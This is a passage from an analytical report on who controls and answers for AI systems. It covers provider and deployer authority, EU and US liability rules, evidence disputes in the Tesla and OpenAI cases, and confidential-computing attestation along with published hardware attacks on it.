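OpenAI's arrangement should produce better evidence, but the public cannot tell whether it does. OpenAI has published only parts of the contract, and they leave unclear how much classified text its staff can read, whether a classifier can block a request mid-operation, and who decides when OpenAI and the military interpret a law differently. Amodei called the safety measures "safety theater" in an internal message that the news site The Information published. He was criticising a rival that had just won a contract after his company lost its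 own, so his remark is weak evidence against the measures. OpenAI has an equally obvious interest in saying they work.

### Microsoft's withdrawal from an Israeli unit

In 2025 Microsoft withdrew some services, mainly cloud storage, from a military customer. On 6 August the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft opened a review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services.

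Smith said Microsoft had not read the customer's files, because its privacy commitments did not allow it to. It had looked at its own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages, which supported parts of the Guardian's story, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft could therefore establish what services the unit was buying, but it had to rely heavily on the journalists to learn what the unit was doing with them.

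A central provider can have the power to withdraw a service but know little about when to use it. Microsoft had reviewed its work with the Israeli military earlier in 2025, and in May said it had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. But the storage at issue was on Microsoft's servers, and it took a newspaper investigation to reveal it.

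The withdrawal also had a limited effect. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, and apparently planned to move it to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft could end its part in the surveillance, but it couldn't make the unit delete the recordings. Still, moving such a large archive takes time and money, so one company's refusal can make a practice more expensive even if it doesn't end it. If the unit had kept everything on its own servers, Microsoft could have withdrawn only software updates.

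### Wang's argument for the customer

Nobody had agreed in advance whether a provider should make such decisions. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, argues that it usually should not. Writing about businesses, Wang holds that final authority over an important action belongs to the organisation that authorises it and bears the consequences. The provider may limit what its models can do, but it should not decide whether a particular hospital or bank goes ahead with such an action.

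Much of the argument depends on local knowledge. Suppose an AI agent is about to send a file to an outside law firm. The provider can see the transfer, but it probably doesn't know whether the firm is an approved partner, whether the account belongs to the company, or who had to sign off. Wang makes a similar point about an agent that changes a company's payment system, or gives a contractor temporary access to it. A provider with the final say would have "authority without consequence".

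Wang compares the two positions on six criteria:

| Criterion | What it asks | Provider has final authority | Deployer has final authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence alignment | Does the party that decides also bear the results? | Weak to moderate | Strong |
| Context sensitivity | Can it tell apart actions that look alike but differ in their setting? | Moderate | Strong |
| Runtime portability | Does the system of control survive a change of software or supplier? | Weak | Strong |
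| Evidentiary closure | Does it leave a record that can withstand later scrutiny? | Moderate | Strong |
| Frontier-risk visibility | Can it notice dangerous new abilities early? | Strong | Moderate |
| Anti-concentration | Does it avoid giving more power to a few companies? | Weak | Strong |

The ratings are Wang's own judgements, so five wins out of six don't settle the matter. For some of them, Wang also assumes that the deployer is well run. The rating for evidence, for example, depends on the organisation keeping the kind of action certificates Wang recommends, and many owners keep far poorer records. Wang cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of technology chiefs said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. This supports the complaint that people are held responsible for systems without having enough control over them, but giving those chiefs more authority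 would help only if they used it well.

Wang concedes that providers may see dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons or hacking, before any customer could. Provider authority is then "often necessary" in deciding whether to release a model or give it access to dangerous tools. Wang would even accept an emergency veto over a catastrophic deployment. Providers could also set minimum safeguards for everyone and let each organisation make its own decisions beyond those.

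This division works well for the law firm's file. It is less clear for the Pentagon, because lethal autonomous warfare is both a dangerous ability and a particular customer's use of the model. Anthropic could defend its restriction as a safety limit on Claude, and the Pentagon could object that it interferes in a military decision.

### Who else bears the consequences

The principle also assumes that the organisation using a model is the one harmed when things go wrong. At the skin clinic, the patient with the melanoma suffered first. In the military case, a failed operation would hurt the Pentagon, but the uses Anthropic wanted to prevent would hurt people such as an American under unlawful surveillance or a family that an autonomous weapon misidentified as soldiers. None of Wang's six criteria directly covers people outside the organisation, who might prefer that somebody else had a veto.

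A provider may deserve the last word because it knows its model best. In January, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic's limits came from its understanding of how Claude behaves and fails. That reasoning supports the restriction on autonomous weapons fairly well, because a company that has watched its model make mistakes in many settings may know that the model is too unreliable to choose targets, even if it passes the customer's tests.

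The argument is weaker for surveillance. Anthropic did give a technical reason, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, but its main concern was that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. Many people would agree, but engineers have no special authority on how a democracy should balance privacy and security. Elected officials and courts have a better claim to decide that, provided the public and the courts can find out what the government is doing, which secrecy makes harder.

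A provider's veto also protects only the people the provider chooses to protect. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans but allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, so a Venezuelan could not rely on the company any more than on the Pentagon. Microsoft acted on behalf of foreigners after a newspaper embarrassed it, but the Palestinians whose calls the unit recorded had no right to demand this.

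Who has the last word could therefore depend on the kind of decision. A customer should usually decide when any harm would fall mainly on itself, and a provider should be able to withhold a capability it has good reason to think is dangerous. When both want to do something that harms outsiders, neither is a suitable final judge. When they disagree about such harm, a provider's refusal is useful because it makes the disagreement public, as Anthropic's did, but it doesn't prove that the provider is right.

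### Three providers

A provider's refusal matters more if the customer has few alternatives. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic had 40% of American companies' use of language models through programming interfaces, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Together they had 88%. Antitrust regulators often measure concentration by adding up the squares of the market shares:

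40² + 27² + 21² = 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770

The remaining 12% adds little. American regulators' 2023 guidelines for mergers treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

The estimate comes from a survey of about 500 business decision-makers, and Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which ranked first. The estimate is a year old and measures the market for hosted models, so it may leave out companies that run open-weight models on their own servers. Still, the direction of the estimate is plausible. Wang cites Stanford University's finding that companies produced more than 90% of notable frontier models in 2025, while the average score on an index of how much developers disclose fell from 58 to 40.

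Competition among three providers gave the Pentagon enough choice. It reached its agreement with OpenAI on the day it broke with Anthropic, and allowed up to six months for removing Claude. A small company, by contrast, cannot negotiate its own terms, and if all three providers refuse the same use, it has to give up that use or turn to an open-weight model. OpenAI says several other leading developers generally share its limits on military use. Shared limits could protect the public well, since a customer who wanted mass surveillance could not simply change supplier. But it would be worrying if three companies agreed to refuse help to a trade union or to a newspaper investigating them.

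The customer also depends on the provider's government. The American export order of June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two models for customers everywhere, including foreign hospitals and companies that had no part in the dispute. Open weights protect against such a decision, but only for models the user has already downloaded and can afford to run.

### Open weights under authoritarian rule

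This independence matters most to people threatened by their own government. Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation, an American organisation that supports dissidents, argues that open-weight models are important for people under authoritarian rule. Suppose a journalist in such a country has 3,000 leaked documents about police corruption. If she uploads them to a model run by a domestic provider, the police may be able to order the provider to hand them over. A foreign provider may not serve her country, or the government may block it. A model on her laptop can summarise the documents without an internet connection.

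She can also change a model that repeats her government's views. For example, DeepSeek's R1 avoided questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre when the Chinese company released it in January 2025. Within weeks, the American company Perplexity published a fine-tuned version that answered them. Users of DeepSeek's hosted service could not have made that change.

A dissident who runs a model locally still faces risks. The police can seize her laptop, which may hold her documents and past questions. If she has only an old phone, she may be limited to a small, unreliable model. She may be safer using a foreign provider that deletes her requests than keeping incriminating files on a computer at home, if she can reach the provider without revealing who she is.

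Her government can download the same weights. In 2024, researchers with links to the Chinese military described adapting one of Meta's early Llama models for intelligence work, although Meta's licence prohibited military use. Meta could object but could not stop them. An interior ministry that wants to sort millions of intercepted messages can also afford far more computers than a journalist, so it may gain more in absolute terms from a powerful open model.

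But a wealthy government usually has other ways to get such a model. It can train one, pressure a local company to provide one, or perhaps buy one from a friendly foreign supplier. The journalist has few of these options, so withholding open weights from everyone would probably hurt her more than the ministry, at least for models small enough to run on her laptop. This could be different for the largest models, because she couldn't run them anyway.

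## Who answers for harm, and who holds the evidence?

A patient whose cancer a model missed needs someone the law holds responsible and evidence of what the model did. The law assigns responsibility mostly by role, and an owner who runs a model locally may take on roles that a company would otherwise fill.

### Logs and human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives separate duties to the deployer of an AI system and to its provider, which develops the system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, including tools for choosing between job applicants and many medical devices. Four articles concern records and oversight:

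- **Article 12** requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life.
- **Article 14** requires the provider to design the system so that people can understand its limits, disregard its answers and stop it.
- **Article 19** requires providers to keep the automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent that the logs are "under their control".
- **Article 26** gives deployers the same duty for the logs under their own control. They must also follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, and report serious incidents.

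The duty to keep logs therefore depends on who has them. A hospital that runs a model on its own server must keep the logs. If a company hosts the model instead, the company must keep its logs and the hospital must keep whatever it records itself. A provider that has delivered a model to an air-gapped network has no logs of its use to keep.

Six months may be too short. In the melanoma example, the patient asked in December about a letter the model had sorted in April. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months would have destroyed the relevant log in October. However, the Act also requires a retention period appropriate to the system's purpose, and medical records laws may require a longer one.

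Zexun Wang compared the Act with official guidance from the United States, Singapore, Japan and Canada, and found that the EU puts the most weight on providers. The Act still lets deployers decide how to organise their own staff for oversight.

### What applies in December 2026

None of these four articles binds anyone yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. A law firm's guide, Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, sets out the new timetable:

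| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Enforcement by the EU's AI Office | 2 August 2026 |
| Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot; labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of children, or of identifiable adults without their consent | 2 December 2026 |
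| High-risk systems used in areas such as employment, education and policing | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Older systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. So for now, the AI Act does not require a clinic to keep logs of its triage tool, although data protection law or medical device rules may.

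The European Union's new ban on sexual images also applies to open models, but the rules take into account how much control a provider keeps. The EU suggests that a provider that still controls its system, for example through a website, could monitor and report misuse. When someone gets around the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, and the regulation mentions open-source releases as an example. This is sensible, but it means that a developer that gives up control has less to do after release.

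A hobbyist who runs a model on a laptop has no deployer duties under the Act, because it excludes purely personal use. Someone who makes abuse images at home would instead be liable under criminal law.

### When an owner becomes a provider

A clinic that builds a triage tool from a general-purpose model becomes the tool's provider, even if only the clinic uses it. Under Article 25, a clinic that uses an ordinary hosted chatbot to sort patients can become its provider too, because the clinic has given the chatbot a new, high-risk purpose. Anyone who substantially modifies an existing high-risk system, or puts their own name on it, also becomes its provider.

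The clinic would then have to test the system, document it and build in logging, which it might have expected a supplier to do. The original system's maker must normally help by providing information, unless it clearly said that its product should not be turned into a high-risk system.

Becoming the provider of the underlying model takes much more. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original training. Training takes roughly six calculations for each weight and each token of text, so for one model the comparison comes down to the amount of text. Suppose a developer trained a model on 36 trillion tokens, and a clinic fine-tunes it three times over on 20,000 letters of 500 tokens each:

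threshold = 36 trillion / 3 = 12 trillion tokens

the clinic's fine-tuning = 20,000 × 500 × 3 = 30 million tokens

The clinic is below the threshold by a factor of 400,000. It would be responsible for its triage tool, but it would not have to explain how Alibaba trained Qwen.

The clinic might even avoid the high-risk rules. A medical device counts as high-risk under the AI Act only if it needs an outside assessment, and EU law exempts some devices that a health institution makes and uses itself from this assessment. A tool the clinic builds could therefore face less scrutiny than the same tool from a supplier. The exemption applies only if, among other conditions, no equivalent product on the market would meet the patients' needs.

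### Open-source exemptions

The AI Act largely exempts free and open-source AI systems, but not those that are high-risk, fall under one of its bans, or must carry a label. The clinic therefore cannot exempt its triage tool by publishing the code.

Developers of open general-purpose models are separately exempt from preparing technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, provided they publish the weights, describe the model's design and use, and charge nothing for it. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A model small enough for a clinic's server will often fall below this threshold.

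The clinic may therefore have to prove its tool is safe while the company that trained the model owes it little information. A clinic that builds on a hosted closed model should get more documentation, though it cannot examine the weights.

### The Product Liability Directive

A fine under the AI Act does not compensate the patient. The new Product Liability Directive makes compensation easier to get for products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Older products stay under a 1985 directive.

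The new directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or on a company's servers. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data.

Under the old rules, a manufacturer could usually escape liability by showing that the defect arose after it released the product. That defence no longer works for software the manufacturer still controls, and being able to send updates counts as control. A provider that makes a hosted model worse with an update, much as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025, could be liable for resulting injuries. A manufacturer that fails to supply an update needed for safety could also be liable. An open-weight developer's liability is less clear, because it can publish a corrected version but cannot install it for users. Courts will have to decide whether that amounts to control.

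The directive also helps claimants who cannot examine how the product works. If a claimant makes a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant does not comply, if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned. It must also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

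The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who posts a fine-tuned model online is normally safe from claims under it. But a company that builds the volunteer's model into a product it sells is liable for defects in the whole product, including the free part. It is uncertain whether a large company acts commercially when it gives away weights partly to attract customers to its paid services.

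A defendant might also argue that bad advice is not a defective product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that printing a harmful health tip did not make a newspaper defective. The tip told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours when the writer meant minutes. The maker of a general chatbot could try this argument, but it seems much weaker for a triage tool, whose whole purpose is to label letters correctly.

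### State laws and federal bills in the United States

The main American state laws on advanced AI target developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, and the largest must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours.

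Publishing a model's weights does not exempt a developer from either law, but neither imposes duties on a clinic that runs the model. The laws would also do little for the patient. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and neither law lets injured people sue under it. An open-weight developer may never learn of an incident on someone else's server.

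An injured American must therefore rely on ordinary state law about medical negligence and defective products. The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would create a federal right to sue the developers of AI systems. It would also cover some local use, because deployers could be liable if they substantially changed a system or deliberately misused it. The main bills on the most powerful models focus on the models' developers. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

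### One missed melanoma, two arrangements

Suppose the skin clinic is a private business in the EU and the missed melanoma happens in 2029, when all the European rules above apply. In the first version, the clinic has fine-tuned an open-weight model on its own letters and runs it on a server in the basement. In the second, the clinic pays a vendor for a hosted triage tool that the vendor built on a large provider's model. In both versions, the tool marks the letter as routine, a doctor accepts the label, and the patient learns eight months later that she has cancer.

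| | Fine-tuned open model in the basement | Hosted triage tool |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the patient can sue | The clinic for negligence, and probably also as the tool's manufacturer; the model's developer only if the release was commercial and the original model was defective | The clinic for negligence; the vendor as manufacturer; the model's provider if its part was defective |
| Who has the records | The clinic has the letter, the answer, the logs and the exact model; the developer has the training records | The clinic has the letter and the answer; the vendor has the instructions and its logs; the provider has the model and perhaps its own logs |
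| Who can falsify them | The clinic, which holds every copy | Each party can alter its own records, but another party's copy may contradict them |

Running AI locally makes it easier to find someone to sue, since the clinic built the tool, ran it and treated the patient. But the clinic may have little money or insurance, while a large provider can pay almost any award. If the model's developer is in China, a patient in Europe might also struggle to sue it.

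The local arrangement also gives the clinic complete control of the evidence against it. A manager could change the log to show that the model had marked the letter urgent and a doctor had overruled it, or could replace the model file with a later version. This is harder with the hosted tool. If the vendor's log shows that the tool returned "routine" at 10:14 on 12 April, the clinic cannot easily claim otherwise. The three parties also have reason to contradict each other, because each would like another to pay. This protection disappears if the vendor and the provider have agreed to delete everything.

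A court cannot order a clinic to disclose logs it never kept, so that clinic could seem better off than one that kept them honestly. The AI Act partly reduces this advantage. If the tool was high-risk and could not record events as Article 12 requires, the patient can argue that it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement and ask the court to presume a defect. But the clinic could reply that the logging rule was not meant to prevent missed melanomas, and nobody yet knows which argument the courts will prefer.

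She would have less help with a negligence claim, where the rules of evidence vary by country. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned a separate proposed directive that would have eased the burden of proof in such claims against users of AI as well as its makers.

### Blame among many contributors

Even complete records may not settle who was at fault. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding people responsible for computer failures: many people contribute to a system, so no individual seems to have caused the harm; people treat bugs as inevitable; they blame the computer; and companies claim ownership of software while denying liability for it.

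The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s, some of them fatal. Programming errors contributed, but so did the removal of mechanical safety devices, poor testing, obscure error messages and a slow response to the first reports. Discussing the case, Nissenbaum argued that several people can each be fully responsible for the same harm. She recommended strict liability for software producers, much like the rule the EU has now adopted.

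Cobbe, Veale and Singh applied a similar analysis to modern AI in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023). They describe systems in which one company supplies the model, another the computing and a third the application, with data passing between them. Each company can see the ones next to it but often knows little about those further along. They call this limit an "accountability horizon". A clinic that uses a hosted tool may know the vendor well but not know which provider supplies the model.

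A local model also has many contributors. The clinic's tool might start with an Alibaba model that a start-up fine-tuned on medical articles and an anonymous volunteer quantised to fit on a smaller graphics card. The clinic then trained it on letters that two of its doctors had labelled. These four contributors have no contracts with each other, and the volunteer may be impossible to find.

But the clinic can test each version of the model if it has kept the files. Suppose Alibaba's original, the start-up's version and the quantised version all mark the patient's letter "urgent", but the version trained on the clinic's own letters marks it "routine". The clinic's training is then the likely cause, and its staff can check whether the two doctors mislabelled similar letters. A customer of the hosted tool would need the vendor and the provider to run the equivalent tests. The results are only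 a guide to legal blame, which may also depend on whether the start-up warned against using its model for triage.

Under the Product Liability Directive, the patient doesn't have to work out each party's exact share of the blame. If several parties are liable for the same harm, she can claim the whole amount from any of them, and they can settle who pays what among themselves. Sokhansanj proposes safe harbours for responsible contributors to local AI, which would protect them from liability if they meet certain conditions. This could encourage volunteers to document and test their models, but each safe harbour would also leave an injured person with one fewer party to sue.

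### Tesla's missing crash data

Having copies in two places mattered after a fatal Tesla crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot engaged in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car went through a junction at about 62 miles per hour, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

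Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that immediately after the crash, the car sent Tesla's servers a "collision snapshot", a record of what its cameras had detected. Once the servers confirmed receipt, the car marked its own copy for deletion, which is standard practice. About two months later, a police investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted.

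For years Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it did not have the snapshot. In 2024 the lawyers got the computers back from the police and hired a hacker known for recovering data from damaged Teslas. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it contained. The hacker objected because starting it could trigger a software update and destroy the evidence. He worked from an exact copy of its memory instead, and within minutes found the data and the confirmation from Tesla's servers.

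Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along, although one of its engineers testified that someone at the company had probably deleted the central copy. Its lawyer called the company "clumsy" but denied that it had hidden anything, since the data showed that McGee had had time to react. Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but ordered the company to pay for recovering it.

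In August 2025 the jury assigned Tesla 33% of the blame and McGee the rest. It put the victims' losses at $129 million and added $200 million to punish Tesla:

Tesla's share of the losses = 33% × $129 million ≈ $43 million

total = $43 million + $200 million = $243 million

Under the EU's new directive, a manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced because someone else was also at fault. Tesla might have had to pay the full $129 million and could then have tried to recover part of it from McGee, though European courts would probably have valued the losses much lower and awarded no punitive damages.

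Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief asking the court to reverse the judgment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which also supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending on its case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

The local copy allowed outsiders to disprove Tesla's account, which they could hardly have done if the only record had been on Tesla's servers. But they were lucky that the police had kept the computers and that the deleted data had survived. They also needed an expert with rare skills, who told Thadani and Siddiqui that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today because Tesla had since tightened its controls. A computer in the owner's car gives the owner little independent evidence if only the manufacturer can read it.

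### The order to hand over ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to train models, and several other publishers have since joined the case. They also want to know how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles. The best evidence is in OpenAI's logs of ChatGPT's responses to users, and the newspapers had no copy of their own.

On 13 May 2025, in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including conversations that users had asked OpenAI to delete and those that privacy laws might require it to delete. The general duty to keep newly deleted conversations ended that September, but for several months people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit could not make OpenAI erase what they had written.

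The newspapers then asked for the conversations themselves, at first 1.4 billion of them, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that they later sought a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024, excluding those of business customers and people using OpenAI's programming interface. OpenAI offered to search for relevant conversations and hand over only those. In January 2026 Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's order to produce all 20 million and rejected OpenAI's privacy objection, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI says it complied, after removing or masking personal details and restricting what the newspapers could copy.

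In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026)).

The newspapers now dispute whether the sample is reliable. In a motion of 9 July, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations or compressed them into an unsearchable form, and that some deletions continued after the order to preserve them. They also say it replaced millions of the conversations they had requested with different ones. According to the motion, OpenAI told the court for two years that it could not readily search its training data and logs, until an employee's second sworn interview in April 2026 showed that it could and already had.

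A large sample does not solve the problem if the deletions were uneven. Suppose one conversation in a million reproduced a newspaper article. A fair sample of 20 million conversations would contain about 20 such conversations. If people who had used ChatGPT to get round a paywall deleted half of them, and nobody deleted anything else, the sample would contain about 10. A sample twice as large would contain more examples, but the estimated rate would still be half the true rate.

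The newspapers want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to instruct the jury that ChatGPT reproduced their work substantially and systematically. These are allegations by one side. In ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026), one of their lawyers accuses OpenAI of "hiding and destroying evidence". MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied in August that the newspapers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid having to prove their case. OpenAI also accuses The Times of deleting records of its own use of OpenAI's models. The motion appears to be undecided. The main copyright question also had no ruling as of early November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

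The court could at least order one company to preserve the evidence, produce it and send a witness to explain it. Using that power reduced the privacy of millions of users, and after more than two years the two sides still disagree about what the evidence shows. If ChatGPT had been an open-weight model that people ran at home, the newspapers could have tested it on their own computers, without OpenAI's permission, to see whether it could reproduce their articles. But they would have had no practical way to find out how often users had asked it to do so.

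## Can local control be combined with outside checks?

Tesla's account of its missing data was discredited because a copy of the evidence had survived outside its control, largely by luck. Several designs are meant to give outsiders such a check without relying on luck. Some protect a user's data on someone else's server, and others make an owner's records harder to falsify.

### How a chip proves what it is running

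Attestation, a chip's signed statement of which software it is running, relies on a protected area that the rest of the computer cannot read or alter. It usually works like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in the protected area and publishes what other people need to check its signatures.
2. As the computer starts, the chip calculates a hash, or short fingerprint, of each piece of software. The hash changes if anyone alters even one character. Together, the hashes form the "measurement".
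3. The user's device sends a random number, and the chip signs the measurement and the number together. The number proves that the statement is new and not a copy of an old one.
4. The device checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of a published version of the software.
5. If they match, the device encrypts the user's request so that only the protected area can read it. If they don't, the device sends nothing.

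A server that runs AI models usually needs two such statements, because a graphics chip does most of the calculation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system of Intel processors and Nvidia graphics chips in which the graphics chip releases its encryption keys only after the checks succeed. The hardware then hides the prompts, answers and weights from whoever operates the server. In principle, a provider could use this to put a closed model on a hospital's server without letting the hospital copy it.

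Attestation can show which software is running, but not whether that software is trustworthy. If the measurement included the model's weights, a hospital could confirm that its provider was still running the exact model the hospital had tested in April. The hospital still wouldn't know whether the model had a backdoor, and the provider could still retire it.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has used attestation on a large scale since 2024. When a request is too hard for the model on an iPhone, the phone can send it to servers that Apple designed so that its own staff cannot read the request. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the company puts the measurement of every software release in a public log, from which it cannot remove an entry without detection. The phone encrypts its request only for servers whose measurements match the log. The servers delete the request after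 answering it and have no remote login for staff and no general-purpose logging tool. Another company runs a relay that hides the user's internet address.

Outside researchers can download the server software and look for faults, and Apple pays for important findings. Apple promises to publish each release within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if related software updates come out. Phones may therefore rely on a release for some time before outsiders can examine it.

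Users still have to trust Apple, which designs the chips, approves the server software and writes the phone software that does the checking. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) concludes that attestation gives users only limited guarantees, because Apple effectively owns the keys. In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, where it depends on several companies' chips. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, hardware from at least two independent vendors must attest to any component there that could leak user data, so someone forging the evidence would have to defeat both. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer, and it still decides which software its phones accept.

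Under this arrangement, outsiders can see more of the provider's software, while the provider sees less of what its users do. A hospital worried about confidentiality would like that, but the arrangement gives up much of the monitoring that the case for centralised deployment relies on. As with zero data retention, a classifier could still block requests, but employees could not read a suspicious conversation afterwards. OpenAI's staff could not have debated the Tumbler Ridge account under such a system. A provider could build in a way to report users, but researchers could find it in the published software.

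### WhatsApp's log at another company

WhatsApp uses a similar system, called Private Processing, for AI features such as message summaries. The security company NCC Group (2025) reviewed the service and reports that Cloudflare, an independent internet company, maintains the log of approved software. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, would therefore need Cloudflare's cooperation to alter the log's history. The log also contains hashes of the instructions given to the language model.

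The reviews show that such a system has to get many details right. Trail of Bits found 28 problems, eight of them serious, and Meta addressed them all before launch, according to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp Private Inference pre-launch audit uncovered critical flaws* (2026). One problem was that the chip's statement contained no timestamp or random number from the user's device. An attacker who broke into a server once could therefore have saved its statement and keys and reused them indefinitely, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026).

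Researchers later found that a device can verify a genuine server and still end up encrypting its data for a different, compromised machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying the server's attestation statement to the connection, and none prevented this. WhatsApp's system was among those affected. Meta continues to revise the design and published the third version of its technical description, *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), in October 2026.

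### Stanford's encrypted chat prototype

*Mind the Trust Gap*, by Biderman, Narayan and Ré, describes a 2025 prototype that a Stanford University research group built and that other people can copy. The prototype connects a user's computer to a model on a rented Nvidia H100 chip. The two sides agree on a new encryption key for each session, and the user's computer checks statements from both the server's processor and its graphics chip. Each message carries a counter so that nobody can resend an old one.

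The researchers measured how much this protection slowed the model down. The checks at the start of a chat took two to six seconds. After that, the cost depended mainly on the size of the model:

| Model size | Measured cost of the protection |
|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | About 28.5% slower when handling 4 to 16 requests at once; 22% fewer requests per second on average |
| 8 billion weights | About 4.6% slower when handling 4 to 16 requests at once |
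| 32 billion weights | 0.3% fewer requests per second on average; less than 1% extra delay with long prompts |

The graphics chip calculates at its normal speed, but encrypting everything that passes between it and the main processor takes extra time. This slows large models less because they spend more time calculating for each transfer. The slowdown grew significantly when the system handled 32 or more requests at once, which is common when a company processes documents in bulk. The models that slowed most were also the ones people could most easily run on their own laptops, where they would not need this protection.

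Users of the prototype have to trust Nvidia and AMD, which made the chips. They also have to trust Microsoft, because the demonstration ran on its Azure cloud and used some Microsoft code that outsiders cannot inspect. Biderman and colleagues call the prototype an unaudited academic demonstration and warn against using it for real work without a full security review.

### Forging a chip's statement for $159

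All these systems fail if someone can forge the chip's statement. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) did this with less than $1,000 of equipment, much of it second-hand. They placed a device between a server's processor and its memory to observe the encrypted data. Because the processor encrypted the same data in the same way each time, they could work out the secret key that signs Intel's statements and make an unprotected computer appear protected. They also presented an Nvidia statement from a different computer as their own, and ran a chat application with no protection while passing the checks.

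*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer and even cheaper attack, which uses a device with $159 worth of parts that someone can install in minutes. The device silently discards some of the data the processor sends to memory, so the processor later reads old data as if it were new. On Intel servers, the researchers used this to give a program with a backdoor the measurement of a trusted one. Once the device is installed, the attacker can do everything else through software.

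Some attacks need no physical access. XCA's *Mior* (2026) shows that a malicious operator could read the protected memory of AMD servers or forge their statements using software alone. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting the secret that the first generation of these AMD chips uses to derive its signing keys. *SKYFALL* describes another way to leak data from AMD's protected areas.

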